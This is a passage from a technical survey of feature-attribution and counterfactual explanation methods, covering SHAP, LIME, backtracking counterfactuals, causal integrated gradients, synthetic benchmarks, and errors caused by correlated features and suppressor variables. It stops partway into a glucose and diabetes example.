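In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) used counterfactuals to check whether the features that SHAP and LIME rank highest are necessary or sufficient for a prediction. They generated the counterfactuals with Wachter and colleagues' search and with DiCE, which also rewards counterfactuals for differing from one another. For each of 200 test cases, they requested between one and eight distinct counterfactuals and counted how many they got.

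1. For necessity, allow only the chosen feature to change. The score is the share of requested counterfactuals that the search finds.
2. For sufficiency, hold the chosen feature fixed and let all the others change. The score is how far the success rate falls below the rate with every feature free.

These definitions assume that any feature can change without affecting the others, so they concern direct effects on the model. They also differ from LEWIS's definitions. LEWIS measures sufficiency by giving the feature to people who were refused, while here a feature is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the other features change.

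The top-ranked features did poorly on both measures. On the German credit data, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many scored below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together flipped the prediction almost every time. Sufficiency was near zero on the German and Adult data, because the search could nearly always flip the prediction without changing the top feature.

LendingClub was a partial exception. Its loan grade, which the lender assigns partly from credit scores, ranked first in 98% of cases with LIME and 73% with SHAP. Changing LIME's top feature alone was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but that feature's sufficiency was still below 20% with DiCE.

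These results are a good reason not to tell an applicant that the top SHAP feature decided the outcome. However, they are weaker evidence against SHAP and LIME than they seem. Comparing one feature with 17 others is lopsided, and holding one of 20 features fixed will rarely keep a prediction from changing, however good the ranking. The number of counterfactuals requested also affects the scores. A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value, so if eight distinct counterfactuals are requested, it can supply at most one, and its necessity can't exceed 12.5%.

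The order of the features was more reliable. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary, except for the feature that LIME ranked second on the Adult data. But on a hospital dataset with more than 200 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced more counterfactuals than changing its first-ranked feature.

The quality of the search also affects the scores. On LendingClub, Wachter and colleagues' search often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals with the top feature fixed, which made that feature look more sufficient than it did with DiCE. A low success rate can mean either that the model's prediction is stable or that the search is poor.

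Mothilal and colleagues also turned counterfactuals into attributions by scoring each feature on how often it changed. On the German data, DiCE's scores correlated below 0.25 with those of SHAP and LIME, and the correlation sometimes became negative when the researchers requested more counterfactuals. The two features that DiCE changed most in 98% of cases ranked 13th and 18th in LIME. But Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual search agreed more with SHAP and LIME than with DiCE, so neither counterfactual method can serve as the true answer for judging the others.

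### Backtracking counterfactuals

So far, "if savings had been higher" has meant that something external, such as a gift, raised savings. It could also mean that savings were higher for one of the usual reasons, in which case income was probably higher too. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalises this second reading. An intervention keeps the noise terms and replaces an equation, while a backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and changes the noise terms as little as possible.

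In the lender example, the readings give these increases in the applicant's score:

| Reading | Income is 5 higher | Savings are 3 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Other inputs stay fixed | 5 | 6 |
| Intervention | 8 | 6 |
| Backtracking | 8 | 6 to 16 |

Extra savings of 3 could come entirely from the savings noise term, such as a more frugal year, which adds 6 points to the score. They could also come from 10 more units of income, which adds 16 points, 10 directly and 6 through savings. Any mixture of the two is possible, so the user has to specify which changes in the noise are most plausible, and the answer depends on that choice.

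BRACE, the method in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025), minimises the change in the inputs plus *λ* times the change in the noise terms, without specifying a full probability distribution. With *λ* = 0, it reduces to an ordinary nearest-counterfactual search. As *λ* grows, it approaches the method in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023), which minimises only the change in the noise.

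Fatemi and colleagues present BRACE as a source of actionable advice, but von Kügelgen and colleagues say that recourse requires the intervention reading. The table supports them, since an applicant who receives a gift of 3 gains 6 points, not 16. Backtracking is better for describing what a realistic successful applicant would have looked like. It is also a poor test of causal direction, because von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that models with different causal graphs can give identical backtracking answers.

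## Testing methods on simulated data with known effects

Real data rarely come with known causal effects. In a simulation, researchers write the equations, so they can calculate any effect and see which method's explanation comes closest to the true effect. But they also choose the model, the reference values and the measure of success, and each choice can favour one method over another.

### Building a benchmark

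A benchmark for tabular data has six steps.

1. Write a structural causal model. If no feature causes another, direct and total effects are equal, so a method that uses the causal graph gains nothing from it. If most of the influence starts with a few upstream features, marginal SHAP is certain to do badly on total effects.
2. Sample data from the equations. A small sample penalises methods that have to estimate conditional distributions or causal equations. Strong correlations make the trained model unreliable on the unrealistic inputs that marginal SHAP and LIME create.
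3. Train a model. If the standard is the effect on the outcome, the model's errors count against every explanation of it. If the standard is an effect on the model, accuracy doesn't matter, but the type of model does. A linear model has no interactions, which are a major reason for methods to disagree.
4. Compute the chosen effect by intervention. Set the feature to its value in the case, recalculate everything downstream and record the result. Then repeat this with a reference value and the same noise, and subtract. The reference value can decide the answer. If *f* = (*x* − 1)², moving *x* from 0 to 2 changes nothing, but moving it from 1.9 to 2 raises the output by 0.19.
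5. Run each explainer. The settings matter, such as LIME's bins or SHAP's background data, and so does what each method gets to know. A method that receives the true graph has an advantage over one that doesn't.
6. Compare the scores with the effects. Besides the measure, the researcher has to choose which features to include, since a method can do well on upstream features and badly on the rest.

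Besides the direct calculation of total effects, the comparison should include random scores, which show how well a method can do by luck.

### Measures that pick different winners

Researchers use four main kinds of measure for tabular scores:

- Error in size is the average absolute difference between scores and effects.
- Sign agreement is the share of true causes whose scores have the right sign.
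- Spearman rank correlation measures how well the order of the scores matches the order of the effects.
- Recovery is the share of the *k* true causes that appear among the *k* features with the largest absolute scores.

With *n* features and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d_j* is the difference between feature *j*'s rank by score and its rank by effect. With only three features, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so small benchmarks can't detect small differences in ranking.

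In this invented example, each method wins on two measures.

| | True effect | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Feature 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Feature 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Feature 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Feature 5 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Average error in size | | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Sign agreement | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Causes recovered | | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

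Method A is better for someone who can change only one feature, because Method B ranks feature 2 first, and changing that feature has an effect of 3 instead of 10. The Spearman correlation counts this mistake as a swap of two adjacent ranks. For choosing four features to test in experiments, Method B is better, because Method A's top four include feature 4, which has no effect, and leave out feature 2.

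### Scores that have to add up

SHAP scores must add up to the prediction minus the baseline, but causal effects have no such constraint. If the scores are *φ_j* and the effects are *τ_j*, then

$$\sum_j |\phi_j - \tau_j| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_j \phi_j - \sum_j \tau_j\Bigr|$$

No method with this constraint can have a total error smaller than the right-hand side. On the bicycle day, the scores add up to 1 and the total effects add up to 2.6 (1.6 for season and 1 for temperature), so the total error must be at least 1.6.

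Marginal SHAP (0 and 1), causal Shapley values (0.8 and 0.2) and asymmetric causal values (1.6 and −0.6) all have a total error of exactly 1.6, even though marginal SHAP ranks the two effects in the wrong order and the asymmetric values give one effect the wrong sign.

Comparing ranks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the model also uses wind, which is unrelated to the other features and has a total effect of 1 that day. Its causal Shapley value is also 1 because it shares no credit with other features, so it ranks above season, which has a larger effect but a score of only 0.8. A benchmark that tests how well software computes Shapley values should use the exact Shapley values as the ground truth, while one that tests whether the scores reveal effects should report the minimum error alongside the results.

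Interactions cause another mismatch. If *f* = *x₁* + *x₂x₃*, the second term belongs to two features jointly, so neither has a true contribution of its own. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) group features that share a term and compare totals. Here, they would compare the score for the first feature with *x₁*, and the sum of the scores for the other two with *x₂x₃*. This is fair, but it can't detect a bad split within a group. An explanation that put all the features in one group could also score perfectly without being informative, so Carmichael and Scheirer also report how closely the explanation's groups match the model's terms.

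### How causal integrated gradients works

*Causal Integrated Gradients*, a paper from October 2026, compares rankings because effects don't have to add up to the prediction. Its method, CIG, extends integrated gradients, an attribution method for models with slopes, such as neural networks. Integrated gradients changes the input from a baseline to the actual case in small steps. At each step, it credits each feature with the change in that feature multiplied by the model's slope for that feature.

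CIG uses the same steps but passes some of the credit back along the causal graph:

1. For each feature *j*, train a surrogate model *s_j* that predicts the feature from its direct causes.
2. Move the input from the baseline to the case in small steps.
3. Split each feature's movement into the part that its surrogate predicts from its causes and a remainder, *h_j*.
4. Credit the predicted part to the causes and the remainder to the feature itself.

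The score of feature *i* is then

$$R_i = \underbrace{\int \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,dh_i}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j} \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i}_{\text{indirect}}$$

where the sum covers the features that *i* directly causes. This version passes credit back along one arrow, and a second-order version follows two. In both, the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output.

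In the bicycle example, season moves from 0 to 1 and temperature from 0 to 0.5. The temperature predicted from season is 0.8, which leaves a remainder of −0.3. With a slope of 2, CIG gives season 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and temperature 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6, the same as the asymmetric causal Shapley values. Both methods match the total effect of season but not that of temperature.

### The synthetic test and the true mechanisms

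The paper's main standard is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

$$\text{CATE}_i = E[f \mid do(X_i = x_i), x_{\text{roots}}] - E[f \mid do(X_i = b_i), x_{\text{roots}}]$$

Here *b_i* is the baseline value, and *x_roots* contains the case's values for the other root features (those that no feature causes). Despite its name, this CATE is a total effect on the model's output, not on the outcome.

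The researchers generated random graphs with 100 to 1,000 features and paths at most two arrows long. Each feature with causes was a linear, S-shaped or interacting function of them, plus noise. The outcome was a random linear combination of 20% of the features, plus noise, and the model was a Lasso. For 100 cases in each of five runs, they calculated the Spearman correlation between each method's scores and the CATEs.

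On root features, CIG's rankings were almost perfect, and those of causal Shapley values were nearly as good. Conditional SHAP and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. CIG also did best when the test included all the features, but root features suit it particularly well. The paper gives an example in which *x₁* fully determines *x₂* and both contribute equally to the output. CIG gives *x₂* a score of zero, which the paper describes as correct. But if the output is *x₁* + *x₂*, both features are 1 and the baseline is 0, changing *x₂* from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output, so its CATE is 1.

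Sampling noise may explain part of the gap between CIG and causal Shapley values. The researchers used only 10 joining orders and 50 background rows for the Shapley methods, and only 4 orders and 10 rows for graphs with 464 or more features.

Both causal methods also received the true mechanisms, which are the simulation's equations for how each feature depends on its causes. The results therefore show that the formulas can produce good rankings from perfect causal knowledge, but not how well the methods work with estimated equations. The comparison with integrated gradients was also unfair because that method received no causal information. Anyone with the true equations could calculate the CATEs directly.

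In a follow-up test more relevant to practice, CIG received the true graph but had to learn the equations from data, and its rankings were nearly as good as before. The researchers did not repeat this test with causal Shapley values.

The sizes of the scores were less reliable than their ranks, so rank correlations alone would have missed the errors in size. In a separate check, the researchers compared the indirect parts of CIG's scores under the learned and the true equations. The median difference was 29%, even for features with linear mechanisms. When they removed one of a feature's two causes from the graph, the median difference rose to 79% for linear mechanisms and 74% for interacting ones.

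### Finding regulators in gene data

The other two experiments tested whether CIG could find transcription factors, which are genes that switch other genes on or off. In the first, the simulator Dyngen produced 10,000 cells in each of five runs, with over 2,300 genes left after filtering. A neural network predicted how far into the simulation each cell was. The correct answers were the transcription factors that drive the simulated development, so the experiment tested whether CIG could identify them but not whether it could estimate the size of their effects.

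The best version of CIG scored 97.8 on a scale where a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. SHAP's partition explainer, which groups correlated features, was the best of the methods that did not use the graph.

CIG received the simulator's true network, which already shows which genes regulate others. A ranking based on the network alone would have been a useful baseline, but the researchers instead checked whether CIG's scores changed appropriately from cell to cell, because different transcription factors drive different stages of development. CIG ranked the right transcription factors significantly higher than other genes in all six stages. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, did so in two stages, and integrated gradients did so in none. This is good evidence that CIG's scores did not come from the network alone.

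The second experiment used real blood cells, some of which had been exposed to interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defences. A neural network used 6,941 genes to predict whether a cell had been exposed. Nobody knows the true graph, so the researchers built one from OmniPath, a database of known gene interactions, and removed 399 of its 12,136 arrows to eliminate loops. They took their list of responsive transcription factors from a separate analysis with a tool called SCENIC.

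CIG ranked these transcription factors higher than the other methods, with an enrichment score two to three times as large. But it did much worse at finding the genes whose activity differed most clearly between exposed and unexposed cells. Depending on the cell type, 34–52% of CIG's top ten genes showed a significant difference, compared with 94–100% for DeepSHAP and integrated gradients. The researchers attribute this to upstream regulators often changing little themselves. That is plausible, but differences in gene activity are the better-measured standard, and the methods without a graph did better on it.

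Neither experiment tested effects on the outcome, because no gene can change how long a simulation has been running or whether a scientist added interferon to a dish. The results support using CIG to look for regulators if a reasonable graph is available.

### Running time and errors in the graph

CIG's computation grows linearly with the number of features if the graph is sparse and quadratically if it is dense. On Dyngen, the most accurate version took 21 minutes to train its surrogate and 8 minutes to explain 2,500 to 3,000 cells. A simpler version with linear surrogates took about 5 minutes in total. The interferon experiment took 3.8 hours for 5,090 cells.

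Averaging over many baselines was far slower. A variant with 100 random baselines took nearly 19 hours on Dyngen. In the synthetic test, a similar variant with the same computing budget as CIG did worse, because splitting the budget over ten baselines left only ten steps for each.

The researchers also damaged the graph by removing arrows, reversing them or adding false ones. The table gives the recovery scores on Dyngen when they changed arrows among the genes that drive development. The score with the correct graph was 97.8.

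| Share of arrows | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

Reversing a quarter of the arrows did more harm than removing half of them, presumably because a reversed arrow shifts credit to the wrong gene and a missing one doesn't shift it at all. Similar changes to the arrows among background genes left the score above 96 in every case. The pattern was the same in the synthetic test, where removing or reversing arrows did substantial harm and adding them did very little.

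The result for added arrows is probably too optimistic. The researchers suggest that the surrogate learns to ignore a false arrow because the data contain no real dependency there. That works for arrows placed at random, but an analyst is more likely to add a false arrow between two genes that are correlated through a hidden common cause. The surrogate would then learn the dependency between them and assign credit along the false arrow.

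### When the winner shares a formula with the truth

Four other benchmarks define the truth in different ways. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) used logical formulas, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) used small changes to a model's inputs. Georgiades and Varnava simulated the effects of several actions to test their Causal Attribution Score (CAS). In each case, the method that came closest to the truth used a formula very similar to the benchmark's definition of the truth.

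| Benchmark | Truth | Truth concerns | Best method | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (correlation) | Conditional Shapley values | Model | SHAPR, 0.930 | 0.810 | 0.711 |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (similarity) | Output change after a small decrease in one feature | Model | Gradient, 0.980 | 0.601 | 0.560 |
| Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues (divergence, lower is better) | Degree of responsibility | Model, trained to match the formula exactly | B-ReX, 0.072 | 0.303 | Not tested |
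| Georgiades and Varnava (error, lower is better) | Shapley shares of a joint effect | Outcome | CAS, 0.107 | Not tested | Not tested |

XAI-Bench draws features from known distributions with an adjustable correlation, then computes the outcome from them. The figures in the table are for a neural network and a correlation of 0.5. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that estimates conditional distributions, performed best because the ground truth consists of conditional Shapley values, which can give credit to features the model ignores. The library can also use marginal expectations, which would make the ground truth a direct effect.

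Liu and colleagues tested eight methods, including random scores, and the best method depended on the measure. On the same network, three methods each came first on at least one of five measures. A method called breakDown had the worst agreement with the true Shapley values (−0.127) but the best monotonicity, a measure of whether features with higher scores change the output more as they are added in order. Its monotonicity was 0.562, compared with 0.525 for random scores, so coming first on this measure is little evidence that a method is good.

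LIME's score on another measure, faithfulness, fell by as much as 90% when the correlation reached 0.99. Faithfulness compares a feature's score with how much the expected output changes when that feature becomes unknown. At that correlation, the missing value can be inferred almost exactly from the other features, so the change is small even for a feature the model relies on heavily. The drop is therefore partly due to the measure. XAI-Bench can also simulate data that resembles real datasets by copying their correlations, but correlations don't show which features affect which others, so it can't provide total effects.

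Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make the target explicit by separating truth about the process that generated the data from truth about the model, and choosing the second. Their tabular test has three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A neural network learned whether

$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

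The true importance of a feature is the change in the network's output when the feature drops by one step. For such a small step, this change is almost proportional to the slope, so the gradient method was nearly certain to win. The SHAP and LIME versions in this test instead measured the effect of replacing features with zero.

The two can rank features in opposite orders. Suppose *x₁* = 1 and *x₃* = 0.5. Lowering *x₁* by one step reduces the sum by 0.00006, while lowering *x₃* by one step reduces it by 0.0014, so *x₃* seems over 20 times as important. But replacing *x₁* with zero reduces the sum by 0.5, while replacing *x₃* with zero reduces it by only 0.09, so *x₁* seems more important. The test is sound for questions about small changes, but the low scores for SHAP and LIME don't show that they computed their own quantities incorrectly.

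In the test by Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues, a feature's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other features that must change before changing this one flips the result. In "A or B", if both are true, each has a responsibility of 1/2, because one must become false before the other matters. If both are false, each has a responsibility of 1. The researchers trained networks to reproduce random formulas perfectly and compared seven methods, including their own, B-ReX, which searches for responsibility directly. The figures in the table are for ten-variable formulas that could include "not" and "exclusive or". For formulas with only "and" and "or", B-ReX's divergence was 0.046 and KernelSHAP's was 0.206.

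Even exact Shapley values would not match this ground truth. In "A and (B or C)" with all three true, the responsibilities of A, B and C are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so A has half of the total. A's Shapley value, measured from a baseline where all three are false, is 2/3 of the total. But some of KernelSHAP's error was probably due to sampling, because it did worse at every formula size than another method for computing Shapley values. The features were independent, so the test contained no indirect effects.

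The CAS benchmark is the only one of the four with known true effects on the outcome. Georgiades and Varnava simulated three actions and computed the expected outcome for all eight combinations. They defined the true value for each action as its share of the joint effect under the Shapley formula, which CAS also uses. Suppose one action adds 2 on its own, another adds 4, and together they add 12. The first action's share is 1/3 if credit is divided in proportion to the separate effects, but 5/12 under the Shapley formula. The benchmark counts the difference as an error, although 1/3 is the right share for someone comparing the actions one at a time.

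Across eight simulations, the average error was 0.107 for CAS, 0.173 for shares based on separate effects, and 0.213 for shares based on population averages. CAS's advantage over separate effects grew to 0.091 with stronger interactions and disappeared without interactions, as the formula predicts. CAS identified the most important action with 80% accuracy, only slightly better than the 78% for separate effects. The comparisons with SHAP and LIME used only real data, where the true effects are unknown, so they don't show how far SHAP and LIME scores are from the true values that CAS estimates.

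## Finding errors caused by correlated features and colliders

Correlations between features can cause errors at two stages. During training, they can lead a model to rely on a feature that has no effect on the outcome, and even a perfect explanation of that model will be wrong about what affects the outcome. During explanation, they can change how the explainer divides credit among the features. A better explainer can't correct what the model has learned, so a benchmark needs to show which stage an error comes from.

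### Credit splitting in the explainer

Chen and colleagues use a small model to show what correlation does to the scores:

$$f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$$

Suppose each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, *x₂* and *x₃* have a correlation of 0.8, and *x₁* is independent of both. For the case (1, 1, 1), marginal SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean, which gives attributions of 1, 2 and 3.

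Conditional SHAP also gives *x₁* a score of 1. If we know that *x₂* = 1, we expect *x₃* = 0.8, so *x₂* alone is worth 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4. *x₃* alone is worth 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, and the two together are worth 5. *x₂* contributes 4.4 if it is added first and 5 − 4.6 = 0.4 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 2.4. *x₃* contributes 4.6 or 5 − 4.4 = 0.6, so its score is 2.6.

For two correlated features, Rozenfeld gives a general formula. With these coefficients, it is

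$$\phi_2 = 2x_2 + \tfrac{0.8}{2}\,(3x_2 - 2x_3)$$

The second term is the credit that moves from *x₃* to *x₂*. In unusual cases this transfer pushes the scores apart, although people often describe it as sharing credit. For example, if *x₃* were −1 instead of 1, marginal SHAP would give the correlated pair scores of 2 and −3, while conditional SHAP would give 4 and −5.

The score of 2.4 doesn't match any effect of *x₂* on the model. The direct effect of moving *x₂* from its average to 1 is 2, and the total effect is 4.4 if *x₂* causes *x₃*. The error comes entirely from the explainer, because the formula is known. It can also change rankings, since an independent feature with a coefficient of 2.2 would rank above *x₂* under marginal SHAP but below it under conditional SHAP.

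Marginal SHAP and LIME don't split credit this way, but at this correlation they create many unrealistic inputs. When *x₂* = 1 and the features are normally distributed, *x₃* is below −1 in about 0.14% of real cases but in 16% of marginal SHAP's samples.

### Near-copies in the trained model

Suppose the outcome is *Y* = 2*A* + noise, where *A* and the noise both have a variance of 1. *B* is a copy of *A* with random error (standard deviation 0.1), and it has no effect on *Y*. A linear model that uses only *A* explains 80.0% of the variance in *Y* and one that uses only *B* explains 79.2%, so either could score higher on a modest test set.

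If the model uses only *B*, marginal SHAP gives *A* a score of zero and *B* all the credit. These scores are correct for the model but wrong about what affects *Y*, because raising *A* by one unit raises *Y* by 2 and changing *B* has no effect.

With enough data, the model would give *A* more weight than *B*, but only if *A* is measured accurately. If our record of *A* has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best linear model has a coefficient of 1.78 for *B* and 0.20 for the recorded *A*, however large the sample.

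*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how boosted trees can make an arbitrary choice between near-copies and then reinforce it. Each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree splits on *B*, it removes much of the signal that *A* and *B* share, but what remains slightly favours *B*, so later trees tend to split on *B* again. On a breast cancer dataset with many near-duplicate measurements, the average rank correlation between repeated training runs was only 0.376. Averaging SHAP values over independently trained models raised it to 0.925.

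Stable scores can still be wrong about which features affect the outcome. If half of the models use *A* and half use *B*, averaging their scores gives each feature about half the credit, even though only *A* has an effect.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. Suppose two equally good models rank *A* and *B* in opposite orders. A ranking faithful to each model would have to change between them, so it would not be stable. A stable ranking can avoid contradicting either model only by declaring a tie, which makes it incomplete. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

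Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, measured how much of the error comes from the trained model. They simulated 81 datasets and ranked the features twice with the same explainer, once on the trained model and once on the true equation, so any difference between the rankings comes mainly from the model. The two rankings usually agreed well, but in the worst datasets the correlation between SHAP's two rankings fell to about 0.5. Correlation between features reduced agreement more than non-linear terms or interactions did. In one dataset, the same feature ranked anywhere from 1st to 11th out of 20 across ten models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another.

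They also found that when equally accurate models had more similar SHAP rankings, those rankings were closer to the true ones, with a correlation of 0.79 across datasets. Similarity between the models' predictions was almost useless for this purpose, with a correlation of 0.09. Comparing SHAP rankings is worth doing on real data because it doesn't require knowing the true ranking. It can't catch every error, though, because all the models will rank *B* above *A* if *B* is measured better.

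The problem matters because many researchers treat explanations of models as evidence about the world. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% made this inference.

### The Bank of England staff simulation

In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino published a simulation that seems to show explainers failing even when correlations are mild. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, which were independent in some datasets and correlated in others. The outcome was always a linear combination of the features plus noise.

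They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network. They then applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots (which show the average prediction as one feature varies) and permutation importance (the loss of accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled). They repeated this 500 times and compared each method's ranking of the top ten features with the ranking of the coefficients that generated the data.

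With independent features, the rank correlation was close to 1. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. A single mistake of this kind can lower the rank correlation to 0.45, as happens when the first of ten features drops to last and the others each move up one place.

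Cickovic and Serafino attribute the errors to the explainers' assumption that features are independent. Their design can't establish this because it changes the data, the fitted models and possibly the feature scales at once.

Consider what would happen if we ran marginal SHAP on the generating equation itself. The average absolute score of feature *j* would be

$$|\beta_j| \times E|X_j - \mu_j|$$

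Correlation doesn't appear in this formula, so if the features have equal spread, the ranking matches the coefficients perfectly, however strong the correlations are. This also holds for LIME without bins, partial dependence slopes and permutation importance, which for this equation is 2*β_j*² times the feature's variance. With these versions of the methods and equal spread, the whole drop must come from the fitted models, including any errors they make on the unrealistic inputs that the explainers create. Conditional SHAP is an exception because it can change the ranking by splitting credit among correlated features.

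The linear regression is a useful check because, with 50,000 rows, it should recover the coefficients accurately unless some features are nearly determined by others. Even if the other features explain 90% of a feature's variance, the standard error of its coefficient is only about 1.4% of the noise's standard deviation (for features with a variance of 1). A large drop for linear regression would therefore suggest a problem with feature scales or near-duplicate features.

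The features' scales could matter a great deal. If one feature has a coefficient of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has 2 for both, the first ranks higher by coefficient but SHAP ranks the second higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. The near-perfect agreement with independent features suggests that the scales were similar there, but mixing features to create correlated ones can change their variances. Cickovic and Serafino don't say whether they rescaled the features.

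The features may also have been more strongly related than they seem. Half of the pairs had an absolute correlation above the median of about 0.20, and many weak correlations can combine into a strong dependence. For example, the sum of 25 independent features with equal variance has a correlation of only 0.2 with each feature, but the 25 features together determine it exactly.

By contrast, correlation had little effect on SHAP's ranking in another simulation with 50 features and a linear outcome. In the first-mover study, Caraker and colleagues arranged the features in ten groups of five. For a single tuned boosted-tree model, SHAP's rank correlation with the true importances was 0.985 when the features were independent and 0.975 when those within a group had a correlation of 0.95. This is probably because features in the same group had equal coefficients, so moving credit between them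 did little harm to the ranking. Correlation does more damage when a feature with a large effect is correlated with one that has little or none.

The Bank staff's result is good evidence that a ranking from one trained model can be a poor guide to what drives an outcome, but weak evidence that explainers misdescribe the models. To separate explainer errors from model errors, a benchmark should standardise the features and run each explainer on both the generating equation and the fitted model. Errors on the equation come from the explainer, and any further errors on the fitted model involve the model.

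### Grouping correlated features

Cickovic and Serafino suggest sorting correlated features into meaningful groups, such as credit behaviour or demographics, and scoring the groups. In the three-feature example, this removes the disagreement between marginal and conditional SHAP, because the scores for *x₂* and *x₃* add up to 5 in both (2 + 3 and 2.4 + 2.6, respectively). Grouping also solves the near-copy problem at the group level, because *A* and *B* together get about the same score whichever one the model uses.

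*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves that marginal and conditional scores agree if each group of features is treated as a single player and the groups are independent. Grouping also reduces computation by lowering the number of coalitions, for example from about 10¹⁵ for fifty features to 1,024 for ten groups.

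Scoring features as a group can also reveal influences that are easy to miss in individual scores. If ten near-copies of a feature share a contribution of 5 equally, each scores 0.5 and ranks below an independent feature that scores 1. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) points out that features outside the top ten individually might enter it as a group.

Groups of features are rarely independent in practice, so how they are scored matters. In simulations, *groupShapley* (2021) found that adding up the members' scores often gives a different result from treating the group as one player when groups are correlated or the model is not additive. For example, suppose a model multiplies three independent features that each average zero, and all three equal 1. Each feature scores 1/3, so two of them add up to 2/3, but the same two treated as one player score only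 1/2.

The main drawback is that a group score doesn't identify which feature to change. The joint score for *A* and *B* is correct, but only changing *A* would affect the outcome. Opposite contributions can also cancel. If a model uses the difference between two nearly identical features, their group score may be zero even though the model is very sensitive to each of them. Grouping is a good way to report what a model relies on, but it can't replace a causal analysis for choosing interventions.

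### Suppressor variables

Some features improve a model's predictions without being related to the outcome at all. These are called suppressor variables, because the model uses them to remove noise from other features. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. The outcome *z* is either −1 or 1, and the two features are

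$$x_1 = z + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}$$

with the same noise in both. The model *x₁* − *x₂* recovers *z* exactly. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2 and the two outcomes are equally common, *x₁* alone gives the right answer 69% of the time, *x₂* alone does no better than a coin toss, and the two together are always right.

Permutation importance, measured as the increase in squared error, is 10 for *x₁* and 8 for *x₂*. The suppressor, *x₂*, therefore looks almost as important as *x₁*, which carries all the information about the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and counterfactual explanations among the other methods that can assign importance to suppressors.

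A large feature score can lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model adjusts readings for age to detect unusual ones. The resulting large score for age might look like age discrimination.

The right response also depends on why a feature matters. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a watermark can be a suppressor if it overlaps the object in a picture and helps the model subtract the watermark from the object. In other datasets, a watermark is a shortcut because it appears mostly on pictures of one class. The attribution score alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Removing a shortcut can make a model more reliable on new data, while removing a suppressor makes it less accurate.

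Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. One simple method that meets this requirement here is to score each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for *x₁* and 0 for *x₂*. This method doesn't need a causal graph, so it is a useful baseline for methods that do.

However, the requirement is too strict in general. It would give both switches of the staircase light a score of zero, even though each one controls the light. To distinguish a switch from a suppressor, we need to know which variables cause which.

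### Glucose, breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe use a medical example in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood test:

$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrate} + 40 \times \text{diabetes} + \text{noise}$$

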